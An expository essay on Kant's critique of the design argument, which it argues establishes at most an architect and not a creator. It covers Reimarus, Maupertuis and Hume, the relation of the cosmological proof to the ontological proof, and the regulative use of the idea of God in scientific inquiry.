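# Kant on the Design Argument and on Purpose as a Guide to Inquiry

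## What Kant was arguing against and the terms he used

The design argument infers an intelligent cause from the order of nature, and above all from how well living things fit their way of life. Immanuel Kant (1724–1804), who taught philosophy at Königsberg in Prussia, called it the physico-theological proof and wrote about it on and off from 1755 to 1790. He came to think that the order of nature supports at most an architect, who gives form to existing material, and not a creator, who also produces the material. He also thought that people who study nature should proceed as if someone had arranged it for purposes, without asserting that anyone had. Hamid (2023), in *Physicotheology in Kant’s Transition from Nature to Freedom*, calls Kant's statements on the subject "notoriously ambivalent". The ambivalence comes partly from how much Kant admired the argument he was limiting.

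### Physico-theology and Reimarus

In the eighteenth century, physico-theology was a popular genre of writing as well as an argument. Its writers described a part of nature in detail, pointed out how well its parts served some end, and inferred a God who had foreseen and intended the result. Petersen (2004), in *B. H. Brockes, J. A. Fabricius, H. S. Reimarus*, traces the modern genre to England, where John Ray published *The Wisdom of God Manifested in the Works of Creation* in 1691 and William Derham published *Physico-Theology* in 1713. German readers first encountered the genre in verse. Barthold Heinrich Brockes's nature poems, which began to appear in 1721, went through 48 editions across nine volumes, and Petersen reports an estimate of 750,000 readers. More specialized works followed. Friedrich Christian Lesser wrote a theology of insects, and Johann Albert Fabricius planned one each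 for water, fire and air. Some of these writers took God's existence for granted and wanted only to show his power, wisdom and care.

Kant singled out the German author Hermann Samuel Reimarus (1694–1768), a professor of oriental languages in Hamburg, whose book on natural religion came out in 1754. The 1766 English translation, *The principal truths of natural religion defended and illustrated, in nine dissertations*, names his opponents in its subtitle: Lucretius, Buffon, Maupertuis, Rousseau, La Mettrie and other "followers of Epicurus". The Greek philosopher Epicurus had explained the world by chance collisions of atoms. Jaynes and Woodward (1974), in *In the Shadow of the Enlightenment I*, describe Reimarus as protesting against a revived form of this doctrine, which held that human beings had arisen by chance from more primitive animals.

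Pierre-Louis Moreau de Maupertuis, president of the Prussian Academy of Sciences, was a difficult opponent because he also wanted to find God in nature and objected only to the usual arguments. Isaac Newton had inferred a designer from the planets, which all travel in the same direction on nearly concentric paths, and from the structure of animal bodies. Maupertuis calculated the odds against the planets' lying in one zone by chance as 1,419,856 to 1, but remarked that even these odds leave some probability of chance. He also suggested that chance might have produced countless malformed animals that died because they lacked something they needed, so that we see only the well-equipped survivors. He told his readers to look for God in the most general laws, and mocked an Englishman who had found God in the folds of a rhinoceros's skin.

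Reimarus gave ground. He admitted that the step from fitness to intention still lacked a general proof, and he tried to supply one in stages:

- Every animal species had a beginning. Wallaschek (2020), in *Beiträge zur Geschichte der Zoogeographie*, quotes the reasoning: all animals are mortal and descend from ancestors now dead, so each species must have started from a cause outside itself, and Reimarus denied that the world or its nature could have been the original cause.
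- A maker therefore stands behind the world, and he produced its lifeless part with a view to living things and in agreement with their nature.
- So wherever the material world suits the living, the maker intended it to.

With that last statement as the major premise, any observed case of fitness could serve as the minor premise and yield a safe conclusion. The first stage looks weak, because a line of ancestors could run back without end even though every member was born and died. Defenders of an eternal human race believed exactly this.

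Reimarus took most of his cases from animal behaviour. Animals move skilfully without having learned how. He wrote that their joints only make movement possible, as a marionette's do, and that the skill of using them must come from an intellect. Bees build their cells sparingly, for stores and brood. Predators are cunning enough to live, yet they thin out their prey and never exterminate it. He argued that to fix this proportion, someone must have had a distinct idea of every effect that each power of each animal would have. *Reimarus on Natural Religion, Final Causation and Mechanism* (Leduc 2020) contrasts this approach with that of Maupertuis, who appealed to purpose only in a general law, the principle of least action (roughly, that in every natural change a quantity called action is as small as possible).

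Petersen points out that after this repair the major premise already contains God, so the bees and the predators cannot prove that he exists. They can only illustrate a conclusion that Reimarus had reached by a different argument. Kant later objected that the physico-theological proof in general depends on another argument in a similar way. He still continued to praise Reimarus. In 1763 he judged Reimarus's exposition more useful than any proof that aimed more at logical rigour, including his own (2:161). In 1790, long after he had rejected the argument as a proof, he still called it worthy of veneration and credited Reimarus with an immortal service (5:476–477).

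### The texts and how scholars cite them

Kant once wrote physico-theology himself. His *Universal Natural History and Theory of the Heavens* (1755) explains the origin of the solar system by Newton's laws of motion. It presents this explanation as evidence for God, arguing that nature must proceed in an orderly way even out of chaos. Five later texts matter more here.

- *The Only Possible Argument in Support of a Demonstration of the Existence of God* (1763): Kant argues that nothing would even be possible unless something existed necessarily, and proposes an improved method for physico-theology.
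- *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781, revised 1787): he asks what people can know by reason alone, rejects all the theoretical proofs of God, and gives ideas such as that of God a different job, in guiding inquiry.
- *Prolegomena to Any Future Metaphysics* (1783): a shorter presentation of the same philosophy, in which he calls David Hume's arguments against theism very strong (§57).
- "On the Use of Teleological Principles in Philosophy" (1788): an essay on when students of nature may speak of purposes, with the advice to keep such talk apart from talk of God (8:178).
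- *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790): a book in two parts, the first on beauty and the sublime, the second on purposes in nature.

Scholars cite the *Critique of Pure Reason* by the page numbers of its first two editions, A for 1781 and B for 1787, so A598/B626 means page 598 of the first edition and page 626 of the second. They cite Kant's other writings by volume and page of the collected works that the Prussian Academy began publishing in 1900, so 5:476 means volume 5, page 476. Most translations print both kinds of number in the margin. A section sign, as in §10, refers to Kant's own numbered sections.

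### Purpose and purposiveness

Kant's word *Zweck*, translated as "purpose" or "end", has a narrower sense than the English words. In §10 of the 1790 book he defines a purpose as the object of a concept, so far as we regard the concept as the cause of the object. For example, a house comes to exist because a builder's plan guided the work, so the house itself is the purpose, whereas in ordinary English the purpose would be the shelter or the rent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Immanuel Kant* uses the example of a cook's concept of a vegetable soup.

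Purposiveness (*Zweckmässigkeit*) is a weaker notion than purpose. Suppose a traveller in empty country comes upon four walls, a roof and an opening the size of a person. She has never seen a builder there and knows of no plan, but she cannot conceive how such a thing is possible except by thinking of it as produced according to a concept. She therefore judges it purposive. Her judgment is about how she must think of the thing, and it leaves open whether anyone actually had the concept. Because the two notions differ in this way, Kant can say that beautiful things show purposiveness without a purpose, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant’s Aesthetics and Teleology* explains. He uses the distinction differently for organisms. Reimarus in effect denied the distinction, since once he had his general premise, he inferred the intention of the honeycomb's maker directly from its fitness.

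The traveller is also using what Kant calls reflecting judgment, in which a person starts from the particular case and looks for a concept to fit it. In determining judgment, she would already have the concept and only apply it (5:179).

### Appearances, reason and ideas

Kant's treatment of God rests on a limit he set on all theoretical knowledge. He held that space and time belong to the way human beings perceive, not to things apart from being perceived. An *appearance* is an object as we perceive it in space and time, such as the planet an astronomer tracks or a bee on a comb. A *thing in itself* is whatever an object is independently of those forms of perception. Natural science is knowledge of appearances, but we can have no such knowledge of things in themselves. Commentators disagree over whether Kant meant two sets of objects or one set considered in two ways, and his own phrasing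 encourages both readings. A maker of nature falls outside possible experience on either reading.

Kant also distinguished the *understanding* from *reason*. The understanding supplies concepts, such as cause and substance, that we apply to what we sense. We use reason to infer one judgment from another, and in doing so we look for the condition of whatever we have found. Someone who sees a crack in a wall uses the understanding to judge that frost caused it. If she then asks what caused the frost, and what caused that, because she wants the whole series of causes rather than just the next one, she is using reason, although she can never experience the whole series.

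An *idea of reason* is a concept of a complete whole or ultimate ground to which no possible experience corresponds. Kant names three: the soul, the world as a totality, and God. The philosopher Mattey, in *Lecture Notes*, explains how the idea of God arises. For every pair of opposed predicates, a thing must have one or the other. To determine a thing completely, we would therefore have to compare it with the sum of all possible predicates. Negative predicates only mark the absence of positive ones, so this sum is the total of positive reality. If we think of one individual that contains the ground of all this reality, we have the concept of a most real being, of which every other thing is a limitation, much as each figure is a limitation of one infinite space (A578/B606).

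Kant accepts that a concept can serve as a standard even if nothing corresponds to it. His example is the Stoics' perfectly wise man, who exists only in thought but against whom people can still measure themselves (A569/B597). He objects when someone takes the standard for an existing thing and begins to describe it as single, simple and eternal. Kant calls this hypostatising (A580/B608).

Kant distinguishes *constitutive* principles from *regulative* ones. We use a constitutive principle to assert what an object is. "Every event has a cause" is constitutive for the objects of experience, since Kant thinks that nothing could count as an event in nature for us without a cause. A regulative principle is a rule for conducting an inquiry, and it leaves open what the object is. "For every cause you find, look for a further one" is regulative, and a geologist can follow it without holding that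 the series of causes is infinite or that it has a first member.

### The three proofs

Kant thought that theoretical reason allowed exactly three ways of arguing for God (A590–591/B618–619), and he distinguished them by how much experience each uses. The ontological proof uses none, and the cosmological proof uses only the fact that something exists. The physico-theological proof begins from particular features of this world, such as the planets orbiting in the same direction or the efficient structure of the honeycomb.

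Defenders of the ontological proof, such as René Descartes, start from the concept of a most real being, count existence among the realities it contains, and conclude that nobody can deny the being's existence without contradiction. Kant answers that existence is not a "real predicate", a property that adds something to the concept of a thing (A598/B626). For example, saying that a house exists adds nothing to its plan and claims only that a house matches the plan. Someone who denies that God exists therefore rejects God together with all of God's properties, which leaves nothing for the denial to contradict.

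The cosmological proof starts from the existence of something contingent, which might not have existed, infers that something must exist necessarily, and identifies this necessary being with the most real being. Kant objects to the last step because no one can show that a limited being could not also exist necessarily, as Mattey explains. Justifying that step requires the claim that the concept of a most real being already guarantees its necessary existence, which is the ontological proof again (A607/B635).

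Reimarus's argument from his observations of bees and predators depended on a cosmological proof. If Kant is right about that proof, the general premise that every instance of fitness in nature is intended loses its support, and only the observations are left to support the argument.

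## Why the design argument reaches an architect and no further

Without Reimarus's general premise, the argument rests only on his examples, such as bees and predators. Kant considers how much such examples can prove in the section of the *Critique of Pure Reason* on the physico-theological proof (A620–630/B648–658). His first, short answer is that the proof is meant to establish an all-sufficient being, which is an idea of reason. No experience can ever match such an idea, so no observation of nature can establish that the being exists. Readers who reject Kant's theory of ideas can dismiss this answer, but his longer one relies much less on his own philosophy and might persuade them.

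### The four steps

Kant first puts the proof in order on behalf of its defenders (A625–626/B653–654):

1. Everywhere in the world we find clear signs of an order that follows a definite purpose and shows great wisdom, in a universe of indescribable variety and unlimited size.
2. This order is foreign to the things that have it. Things so different could not have worked together towards definite ends by themselves, unless a rational principle had chosen and arranged them for those ends.
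3. So there is a sublime and wise cause, or more than one, which produced the world through intelligence and freedom, and not merely as a blind, fertile nature.
4. This cause is one, because the parts of the world fit together like the parts of a single well-made structure. We can infer its unity with certainty as far as our observation reaches, and beyond that only with probability, by analogy.

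The argument depends mainly on step 2, which contrasts what materials do when left alone with what we find them doing. Kant calls the order contingent for the things, meaning that their own natures do not produce it. A honeycomb counts as evidence only if wax would not form hexagonal cells by itself. If warm wax settled into hexagons through its own physical properties, people could admire the comb as much as before, but it would no longer be evidence of an arranger in the way the proof needs.

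### The shipwright and his timber

The inference to an intelligent cause rests on a likeness between nature and human art, such as Kant's examples of houses, ships and watches. A shipwright uses oak because it floats and bends when steamed, but he did not give it either property. He is also limited by its knots and by the height of the trees, which restricts how long a keel he can cut from one trunk. Someone who later finds the ship on a beach can reason that planks do not grow in the shape of a hull, so somebody must have shaped them. This is a good inference about the shape, but it doesn't show where oak comes from or why it floats.

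By the same reasoning, the order of nature shows that the *form* of things is contingent and needed a cause, but it does not show this of their *matter*, the substance they consist of. Kant concludes that the proof can establish at most an architect, "always very much hampered by the adaptability of the material in which he works" (A627/B655). Hamid compares this figure to the demiurge in Plato's *Timaeus*, a divine craftsman who imposes order on material he did not make.

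Kant says that the design argument proves "at most" an architect. He does not claim to have shown that matter is uncreated. The shape of a ship's hull is compatible with the shipwright having planted the oaks himself, but it is no evidence that he did. What we know about shipwrights suggests that he didn't, since every maker we have watched at work began with some material. So a defender who stresses the likeness to human art makes an architect more plausible and a creator, if anything, less so.

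To prove a creator, Kant says, one would also have to show that the things in the world would be incapable of such order under universal laws unless their substance were itself the product of supreme wisdom. In the case of the ship, one would have to show that wood could not float and bend unless the ship's designer had also devised wood. Comparing ships could not show this, since it would take an argument about why material with such a nature exists at all. Kant thinks such an argument would have to use the bare concepts of contingency and necessity, which people who appeal to observation had hoped to avoid.

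The argument faces a further difficulty that Kant does not spell out. The reason for positing an arranger in step 2 was that things would not have produced the order through their own natures. But if a creator gave them those natures with the order in view, the order presumably comes from their natures, as hexagons would come from self-settling wax. It is then no longer foreign to them, and the evidence for an arranger disappears. A defender can reply that God created material with no tendency towards order and then arranged it in a separate act. This is consistent, but it seems a roundabout way for an all-powerful being to work, and the observations do not favour it over an architect who found the material already there.

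### The earlier version of 1763

Kant had made the point about matter eighteen years before, in *The Only Possible Argument*, where he finds three faults in the usual method of physico-theology (2:118–123). Its practitioners treat all order as specially arranged by God, even where it follows necessarily from general laws. They also discourage research, because people who have found a thing's use tend to stop looking for its natural cause. And they can prove only an author of the connections and artful combinations in the world, not of matter itself. He warns that anyone who relies on this method alone risks falling into a "more refined atheism", in which God shapes and orders matter but does not bring it into existence.

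Kant's objection did not change between 1763 and 1781, but his opinion about whether he could repair the argument did. The improved method of 1763 starts from order that nobody had to arrange. For example, because air has weight and elasticity, animals can breathe and pumps can raise water. The same properties cool hot coasts by day. The sun heats the land faster than the sea, the air over the land thins, and heavier air moves in from the water. This breeze benefits the people on the coast, but it follows from the nature of air and did not have to be arranged for them. Kant thought that when so many useful effects follow from one simple nature, without any special arrangement, the possibilities of things must have a common ground. If so, matter depends on God for its nature as well as its arrangement, and God is more than an architect.

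This is roughly what Kant said in 1781 that a proof of a creator would have to show. But his 1763 repair relied on that book's main argument, from possibility to a necessary being. By 1781 he no longer accepted that argument as a proof, so he gave up the repair but kept his criticism of physico-theology.

### Whether modern physics changes the point

The philosopher Robert Koons, in his lecture *Critiques of the Design Argument*, considers the objection about matter outdated. He argues that, according to modern physics, the world's form and matter are inseparable and both originate in the Big Bang.

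If he is right about the physics, matter had a beginning, and we can ask what caused it. But anyone who argues for a creator from that beginning is using a version of the cosmological proof, and no longer relies on matter's likeness to a ship or a watch. Kant never denied that people could try to reach a creator by switching arguments. He objected only that they did so without admitting it.

Design arguments from the constants of physics challenge Kant more strongly. Their defenders point out that the strength of gravity, for example, seems to lie within the range that allows stars to form. These arguments treat the properties of matter as contingent, so they concern more than its arrangement. However, they can't rely on the comparison with human art here, because we have never observed an artisan choosing a physical constant. Their defenders need another way to establish which values were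 possible and how probable each one was. Even if they find one, a being who chose the values need not be the reason that anything exists for them to apply to.

### Why "very wise" does not describe God

Assuming the world has an architect, Kant next asks what we can know about it. We have observed a large and intricate world, and we may infer a cause in proportion to it. Writers on the subject call this cause very great, astounding, or immeasurable in power and excellence. Kant objects that such words only compare an object with the person looking at it (A628/B656). For example, a passenger who cannot drive a nail may call the shipwright immensely skilled. She would praise him more if she were clumsier, even though his skill would be the same, so her praise doesn't establish how skilled he is.

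Kant wants a *determinate* concept, one that fixes how much power or wisdom the being has. He thinks only the concept of a being with all possible perfection does this. "All-powerful" fixes the amount of power because it leaves none out, whereas "very powerful" could describe many different beings. Getting from "very" to "all" on the evidence of nature would require understanding how the size of the observed world relates to omnipotence, and how its order relates to the highest wisdom. Kant trusts that nobody will be bold enough to claim this. We do not know the whole content of the world, and we are still less able to compare it with everything that might have existed in its place. He makes the same distinction in the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), where he says that we may infer a wise, kind and powerful author from the order of nature, but not one who is all-knowing, all-good and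 all-powerful (5:139).

One could object that Kant asks too much. An astronomer who infers an unseen planet from another planet's disturbed orbit may learn only that the unseen planet has at least a certain mass, but she has still learned something. Koons makes a similar complaint. He accepts that the design argument cannot prove an infinite God, though he thinks an infinite creator is the most probable hypothesis, and he blames Kant's disappointment on "very inflated expectations" of what philosophical theology should provide.

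I think the comparison with the planet helps Kant more than it hurts him, at least on the question of what sort of concept we end up with.

The astronomer has a unit of mass and a law that connects mass with the disturbance she has measured. There is no such unit for wisdom, and no law relating it to order, so even the lower bound on the cause's wisdom stays vague. This objection does not affect the inference to some powerful and skilful cause, only the further step from that cause to God.

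### The leap to a necessary being

Defenders of the proof nevertheless end with an infinite God, and Kant describes how he thinks they get there (A629/B657). Observation takes them as far as admiring the author's power and wisdom. They then abandon it and keep only one result, that the order of the world is contingent. From there they follow the cosmological proof to a necessary being and then to a most real being. Finally, they go back to nature and illustrate this concept with examples, as though they had found the concept there.

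Kant points out that defenders of physico-theology, who looked down on abstract proofs as the cobwebs of speculative minds, depend on one themselves. He concludes that the physico-theological proof rests on the cosmological, and the cosmological on the ontological, so if any theoretical proof of God were possible, it would have to be the ontological one (A630/B658).

Kant's claim that the design argument relies on the cosmological proof seems fairly secure, because apparent design in nature, such as a honeycomb's, doesn't show that any being exists necessarily. His claim that the cosmological proof relies on the ontological proof has been disputed much more.

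### Whether the cosmological proof hides the ontological proof

Kant sets out his reasoning in the style of a logic textbook (A608–609/B636–637):

1. Every necessary being is a most real being. (The cosmological proof needs this claim to arrive at God.)
2. Therefore some most real beings are necessary beings.
3. One most real being does not differ in any way from another.
4. Therefore every most real being is a necessary being.
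5. Claim 4 rests on concepts alone, so the mere concept of a most real being must carry necessary existence with it, as defenders of the ontological proof maintain.

In *Kant on ‘The Cosmological Argument’*, Graham Oppy points out that claim 2 of this passage does not follow from claim 1. "Every dragon breathes fire", for example, can be true without there being any fire-breathing dragons. Oppy shows how to repair the inference: if there is a necessary being, there is at most one most real being, and every necessary being is a most real being, then every most real being is a necessary being. But this repair creates a new problem for Kant, because the cosmological proof derives the premise that there is a necessary being from the experience that something exists. Claim 4 then no longer rests on concepts alone, and claim 5 loses its support.

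Johann Friedrich Flatt, a professor at Tübingen, had attacked claim 3 as early as 1789, using Kant's own doctrine that existence is not a real predicate. Two most real beings would have to share every real predicate, but for all Kant had shown, they could still differ in how they exist, one necessarily and the other not.

The main reply to Kant is that claim 4 does the cosmological proof no harm, even if it is true. Suppose that an investigator learns from the hull that somebody built the ship. She then establishes that only the owner of the yard could have built it, and that the yard has one owner. It follows that the owner built the ship. She did not assume this conclusion, or rely on a separate proof, drawn from the concept of an owner, that owners build ships. Likewise, a statement is not a premise of the cosmological proof just because it follows from that proof. Peter Remnant, Allen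 Wood, James Van Cleve and Oppy have all made this reply: one argument assumes another only if it uses the other as a step, and the cosmological proof does not use the ontological proof in this way.

Kant could answer that if claim 4 is false, something in the cosmological proof must be false too, since claim 4 follows from its premises. That is correct, but he has not shown that claim 4 is false. His criticism of the ontological proof was that we cannot learn from a concept whether anything corresponds to it. This leaves room for the view that a most real being, if there is one, exists necessarily. In another lecture, *Critique of the Cosmological Argument*, Koons adds that existing necessarily might be a property of a thing even though existing is not. He also points out that Thomas Aquinas could consistently reject the ontological proof and accept a cosmological one. For Aquinas, we trace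 causes back until we have to admit that a necessary being exists, and we infer from this that it is possible, rather than the other way round.

Some readers think Kant was right that the cosmological argument depends on the ontological argument but defended the claim badly, and *Does the Cosmological Argument Entail the Ontological Argument?* (1970) takes this position. A better argument may lie in Kant's remark, just before the textbook version, that absolute necessity is "an existence determined from mere concepts" (A607/B635). On this definition, we can identify the necessary being only by finding a concept that guarantees the existence of its object. Claiming that "most real being" is that concept amounts to claiming that the ontological proof works.

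Kant's charge therefore depends largely on how he defines a necessary being, and a defender of the cosmological proof does not have to accept his definition. She can define a necessary being as one that cannot fail to exist, whether or not anyone could tell this from its concept. Forgie, in *The Cosmological and Ontological Arguments*, considers a similar defence of Aquinas, according to which Kant's charge does not apply to Aquinas's notion of a necessary being. On a common reading, Aquinas meant a being that cannot come into existence or perish, which is a much weaker notion than Kant's.

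Kant himself describes a way to identify the necessary being without the ontological proof (A585–586/B613–614). We could rule out every candidate that is incompatible with necessity. If only one remained, it would be the necessary being, whether or not we understood why. Kant again objects that we have no grounds for ruling out limited beings (A588/B616). Koons thinks we can rule out quite a lot. We know that many physical things are contingent, and from this he infers that a necessary being is not physical, had no beginning and has no separable parts.

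The disagreement seems to lie in the step from a necessary being to God. This step is a weak point in the cosmological proof, and Oppy notes that the proof's present-day defenders all use further arguments to support it. Kant identified the weakness but did not show that it could not be repaired.

### Design as one stage of a longer case

Scholastic philosophers, who work in the tradition of Aquinas, accept the objection that the design argument reaches only an architect. Boedder, in *Natural Theology*, a Jesuit textbook, concedes that the argument "does not carry us the whole way" and completes it with the argument for a first cause. He uses the design argument to establish God's intelligence and the first-cause argument to establish God's self-existence, from which he derives unity, simplicity and infinite perfection.

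Boedder denies that this last derivation brings back the ontological proof. He argues that defenders of that proof wrongly reason from a concept that might contain a hidden contradiction. But once we have proved that a self-existent being exists, he says, we know that its concept contains no contradiction, because whatever exists is possible, and we may then work out what else belongs to it. His answer is sound as far as it goes, and it agrees with the reply about consequences and premises.

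Anyone making a long case of this kind must also show that its arguments concern the same being. An argument for an intelligent arranger and an argument for a self-existent cause could both succeed and still be about two different beings, since the arranger might itself be contingent and have its own cause, as a shipwright does. The order of nature does not show that the arranger and the self-existent cause are the same.

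The long case also depends on applying the principle of causality beyond the world we experience, and Kant attacks this separately. If the supreme cause belongs to the chain of natural causes, he argues, we have to ask what caused it in turn. If it stands outside the chain, no law connecting effects with causes can lead us to it, because all such laws concern objects of possible experience (A621/B649). Koons accepts the first half of this dilemma and finds little argument for the second. He adds that if Kant meant to confine knowledge to what the unaided senses perceive, we would have to give up atoms and genes. But Kant did not mean that, since he allows that we can know from the movement of iron filings that a magnetic matter pervades all bodies, although our senses are too coarse to perceive it (A226/B273). For Kant, such matter belongs to possible experience because it has a place in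 space and time and finer senses could detect it, whereas a cause of the whole of nature has no such place.

This second line of attack doesn't depend on the disputed claim about the ontological proof, but it does depend on Kant's view of what causal laws cover, which a scholastic will see no reason to grant. The claim that the design argument reaches only an architect is less open to dispute, since Boedder accepts it without accepting anything else in Kant's philosophy.

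### What Kant leaves standing

Despite his objections, Kant treats the proof surprisingly gently. He writes that it always deserves to be mentioned with respect, as the oldest and clearest proof and the one best suited to ordinary human reason (A623/B651). He thinks it would be useless to try to weaken its authority, because one look at the wonders of nature rouses people from any doubts that subtle speculation has suggested to them. But he rejects the claim to *apodeictic* certainty, the kind a mathematical demonstration has. He recommends a humbler belief, strong enough to quiet our doubts without commanding unconditional submission.

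Kant says that the inference from the order of nature to an understanding and a will might not survive a strict examination, but he declines to conduct one and only hints at the objection (A626/B654). Nature acts by itself, and this activity makes all human art possible, and perhaps reason too. Tracing nature back to a superhuman art therefore reverses the only order of dependence we have observed, in which art comes from nature. Kant nevertheless holds that if we are to name a cause at all, the safest course is to reason by analogy with purposive products like ships and watches, because those are the only cases in which we fully know the cause and how it works.

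Kant grants the inference to an architect only for the sake of argument. He shows that even then, its defenders do not get the conclusion they want.

### Kant and Hume's Philo

David Hume pressed the objections that Kant held back. In his *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion*, published in 1779, three years after his death, a sceptic called Philo questions every part of the design argument. Kant's friend Johann Georg Hamann translated the book into German in 1780, and Kant read the translation in manuscript before the first *Critique* appeared.

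Philo also suggests, in Part V, that someone who admires a fine ship may form a grand idea of the carpenter and then discover a dull man who copied others, in a trade that had improved slowly through many failures. He adds that many people usually join in building a ship, and asks why several gods could not have joined in making the world. Kant's view is close to this. He allows for more than one cause in step 3, says the inference to a single cause is only probable beyond what we have observed, and denies that anyone can infer the absolute unity of the world's author from the unity of the world. In 1790 he even excuses the polytheists of antiquity, because they found good and bad, and purposive and unpurposive, mixed together in nature and could hardly have inferred a single perfect author from it (5:439).

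Kant's objection that art comes from nature, which he only hints at, resembles another of Philo's. In Part VII, Philo says that we often see reason arise from generation, as when animals produce young that can think, but never from anything else. Experience therefore supports generation as the origin of the world at least as well as it supports reason.

Kant and Philo disagree about whether purposive order could have arisen by chance. In Part VIII, Philo revises Epicurus's hypothesis. A finite amount of matter, shuffled for an unlimited time, will eventually fall into every possible arrangement. Some arrangements maintain themselves, and matter that has fallen into one of these will look well adjusted, because its parts could not have lasted otherwise. Philo does not claim that this is true, and he recommends suspending judgment. Kant dismisses the Epicurean explanation as obviously absurd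 (5:391). Hamid objects that it is not absurd as a basis for science, because forms that arose by accident could still behave in stable and regular ways afterwards, which is all a scientist needs to investigate them. Kant's dismissal looks weaker still since Darwin described how small inherited differences can accumulate through survival. Philo lacked this mechanism, which does not require matter to form a whole animal at once by chance.

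Philo also objects, in Part IV, that if order needs an explanation, so does the order in a designer's mind, which leaves us no better off than when we started. Kant replies in §80 of the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* that this objection amounts to nothing (5:420–421). The puzzle about a purposive thing is how its many separate parts came to agree in one plan. Matter cannot supply this unity because it consists of many substances outside one another, but an understanding can if it belongs to a simple substance, and that would answer the question about purpose.

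The weak point in this reply is the word "simple". In the first *Critique*, Kant had argued that we cannot know even our own soul to be a simple substance (A351–361), and we know far less about a mind behind nature. He can therefore say that we have to *think* of the source of purposive unity as a single understanding, but he cannot say that there is one. He handles Hume's criticism of theism in the same way in the *Prolegomena*. Hume had objected that we know understanding and will only from our own case, so we make God in our image when we ascribe them to God. Kant stops claiming to describe God and says only that the world is related to its unknown ground as a ship is to its builder, or a regiment to its commander (4:357). We learn from this comparison how to regard the world, but not what its ground is in itself.

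## How an idea can guide inquiry without being asserted

Kant rejected every theoretical proof of God, but he didn't want students of nature to give up the idea of a wise author. In the Appendix to the Transcendental Dialectic (A642–704/B670–732), which follows his criticism of the proofs in the *Critique of Pure Reason*, he explains that they may use the idea regulatively, to decide what to look for, but must learn what is there from experience alone.

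Kant starts by presuming that whatever has its basis in the nature of our powers must have a proper use, if we can find that use and avoid misuse (A642–643/B670–671). People naturally form ideas of the soul, the world and God, so these ideas presumably have a use too. This is an odd beginning, because it assumes that the human mind is well arranged, which is the very kind of assumption he is about to defend. But most of the Appendix is about how inquirers work, and readers can judge that part without granting that all our powers have a proper use.

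### The imaginary focus

Inquirers begin with separate pieces of knowledge, for example that chalk fizzes in vinegar and that iron rusts. They then form the idea of a whole in which every piece has its place and follows from a few principles. Nobody has ever had such a whole, but inquirers consider their knowledge defective as long as it falls short of the idea (A645–646/B673–674), and they look for the connections that the whole would contain. They can learn only from experience whether a particular connection exists.

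Kant calls this the hypothetical use of reason (A646–647/B674–675). We are certain of particular cases, but the general rule is only a proposal, whereas in a geometrical proof we are certain of a general statement and apply it to a case. We test the rule on several cases, and if they all follow from it, we infer that it also holds for cases nobody has examined. This never proves the rule, because nobody can check all its consequences, but it directs our attention to cases we might otherwise have ignored.

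Kant compares the idea of the whole to an imaginary focus, a point where lines seem to meet although nothing is there (A644/B672). A mirror reflects light from objects behind the viewer, and the rays reach her eye as if they had started from a point beyond the glass. Unless she turns round, she can see the objects only by seeing them there. In the same way, the rules we discover in different fields seem to come from one source, which lies outside any possible experience. Kant calls this an illusion, but adds that we need it to look beyond what we have already experienced, and that it need not deceive us, just as a driver can use her mirror without believing that the lorry behind her is in front.

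The driver, however, can turn round and find out where the lorry really is, and so can know that its image in the mirror is in the wrong place. Nobody can check the source of nature's order in this way, so we do not know whether anything corresponds to the idea.

Kant's main example comes from chemistry (A652–653/B680–681). Chemists had sorted all the salts into two kinds, acids and alkalis, which he calls a great advance. They then asked whether both might be varieties of a single basic material. They had also reduced the earths, the materials of stones and even of metals, to three kinds and then to two, but they still suspected that there was only one, perhaps with a principle in common with the salts. In each case the idea of unity led chemists to a question that they had to answer by experiment. Experiments did not always confirm the unity they hoped for, and later chemists found dozens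 of elements instead of one basic earth.

A system needs differences as well as unity, so Kant pairs the search for common kinds with a search for finer distinctions. He says that chemists could discover different kinds of absorbent earth, chalk and muriatic earth, only because they were already looking for differences that their senses did not reveal (A657/B685). He also thinks inquirers should expect gradual transitions between kinds, and he illustrates this with the history of astronomy (A662–663/B690–691). Astronomers first took the orbits of the planets to be circles. When they noticed deviations, they looked for a curve close to the circle and arrived at the ellipse. Comets deviated further, so they tried the parabola, which is indistinguishable from a very long ellipse over the stretch we can observe. They then found one cause for all these motions, gravitation. Kant adds that we even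 imagine comets travelling from one sun to another on hyperbolic paths, although he thought that experience could never confirm this. He was too cautious, because in 2019 astronomers tracked comet Borisov on such a path from outside the solar system.

### Supposing a wise author

So far the guiding idea has been a complete system of knowledge. Kant brings in God because "seek the greatest unity" is a very abstract instruction, and he thinks we cannot conceive of complete unity without thinking of an object as its source (A681/B709). We therefore think of an intelligence that arranged everything for purposes, and we look for the connections such an intelligence would have made.

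Kant calls this thought a *schema*. Earlier in the book, a schema connects an abstract concept with things in time. For example, the schema of substance is something that lasts while its states change, so we know what to look for when we apply the concept (A144/B183). Nothing in experience corresponds to ideas of reason, so they cannot have a schema of this kind, but they can have a stand-in for one. This is the thought of the greatest possible division and unification of our knowledge under a single principle (A665/B693). The concept of a supreme intelligence makes this thought definite enough to use. We learn from it how to look for connections among the objects we experience, but we learn nothing about an object (A670–671/B698–699).

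Kant therefore distinguishes assuming something *relatively* from assuming it *absolutely* (A676/B704). Suppose a hiker finds rows of scratches on a cliff and studies them as if they were writing, looking for recurring signs and gaps between groups of them. Any patterns she finds are facts about the scratches, whether a scribe or a glacier made them. She has assumed a writer relatively, to help her order the marks. If she held that somebody had actually written them, she would be assuming a writer absolutely. Her case differs from Kant's because she might one day find the scribe's tools, whereas he thinks that no investigation of nature could reach its author.

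Kant stops at the relative assumption because concepts such as substance, cause and necessity serve to order experience, and we have no way of using them to determine an object outside it (A677/B705). He admits that the existence of God involves no contradiction, and that people who deny its possibility know as little as those who affirm it. But he holds that the lack of an obstacle is not a sufficient ground for assuming that something exists (A673/B701). He treats the other ideas of reason similarly. Psychologists should connect a person's mental states as if they belonged to one simple and lasting substance, and students of nature should trace causes as if the series had no first member (A672/B700).

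Kant does assert something about what lies beyond experience. Near the end of the Appendix, he asks whether anything distinct from the world contains the ground of its order. He replies that something undoubtedly does, because the world is a sum of appearances and appearances must have some ground (A695–696/B723–724). He says it is meaningless to ask whether this ground is a substance, or whether it is necessary, but that we may still think of it by analogy with an intelligence. So he asserts that there is a ground, but does not assert that it is intelligent or that it arranged anything. Critics can fairly ask how he knows even this much, since "ground" looks a lot like "cause". But the claim comes from his doctrine of appearances, and a reader who rejects that doctrine can still use his method.

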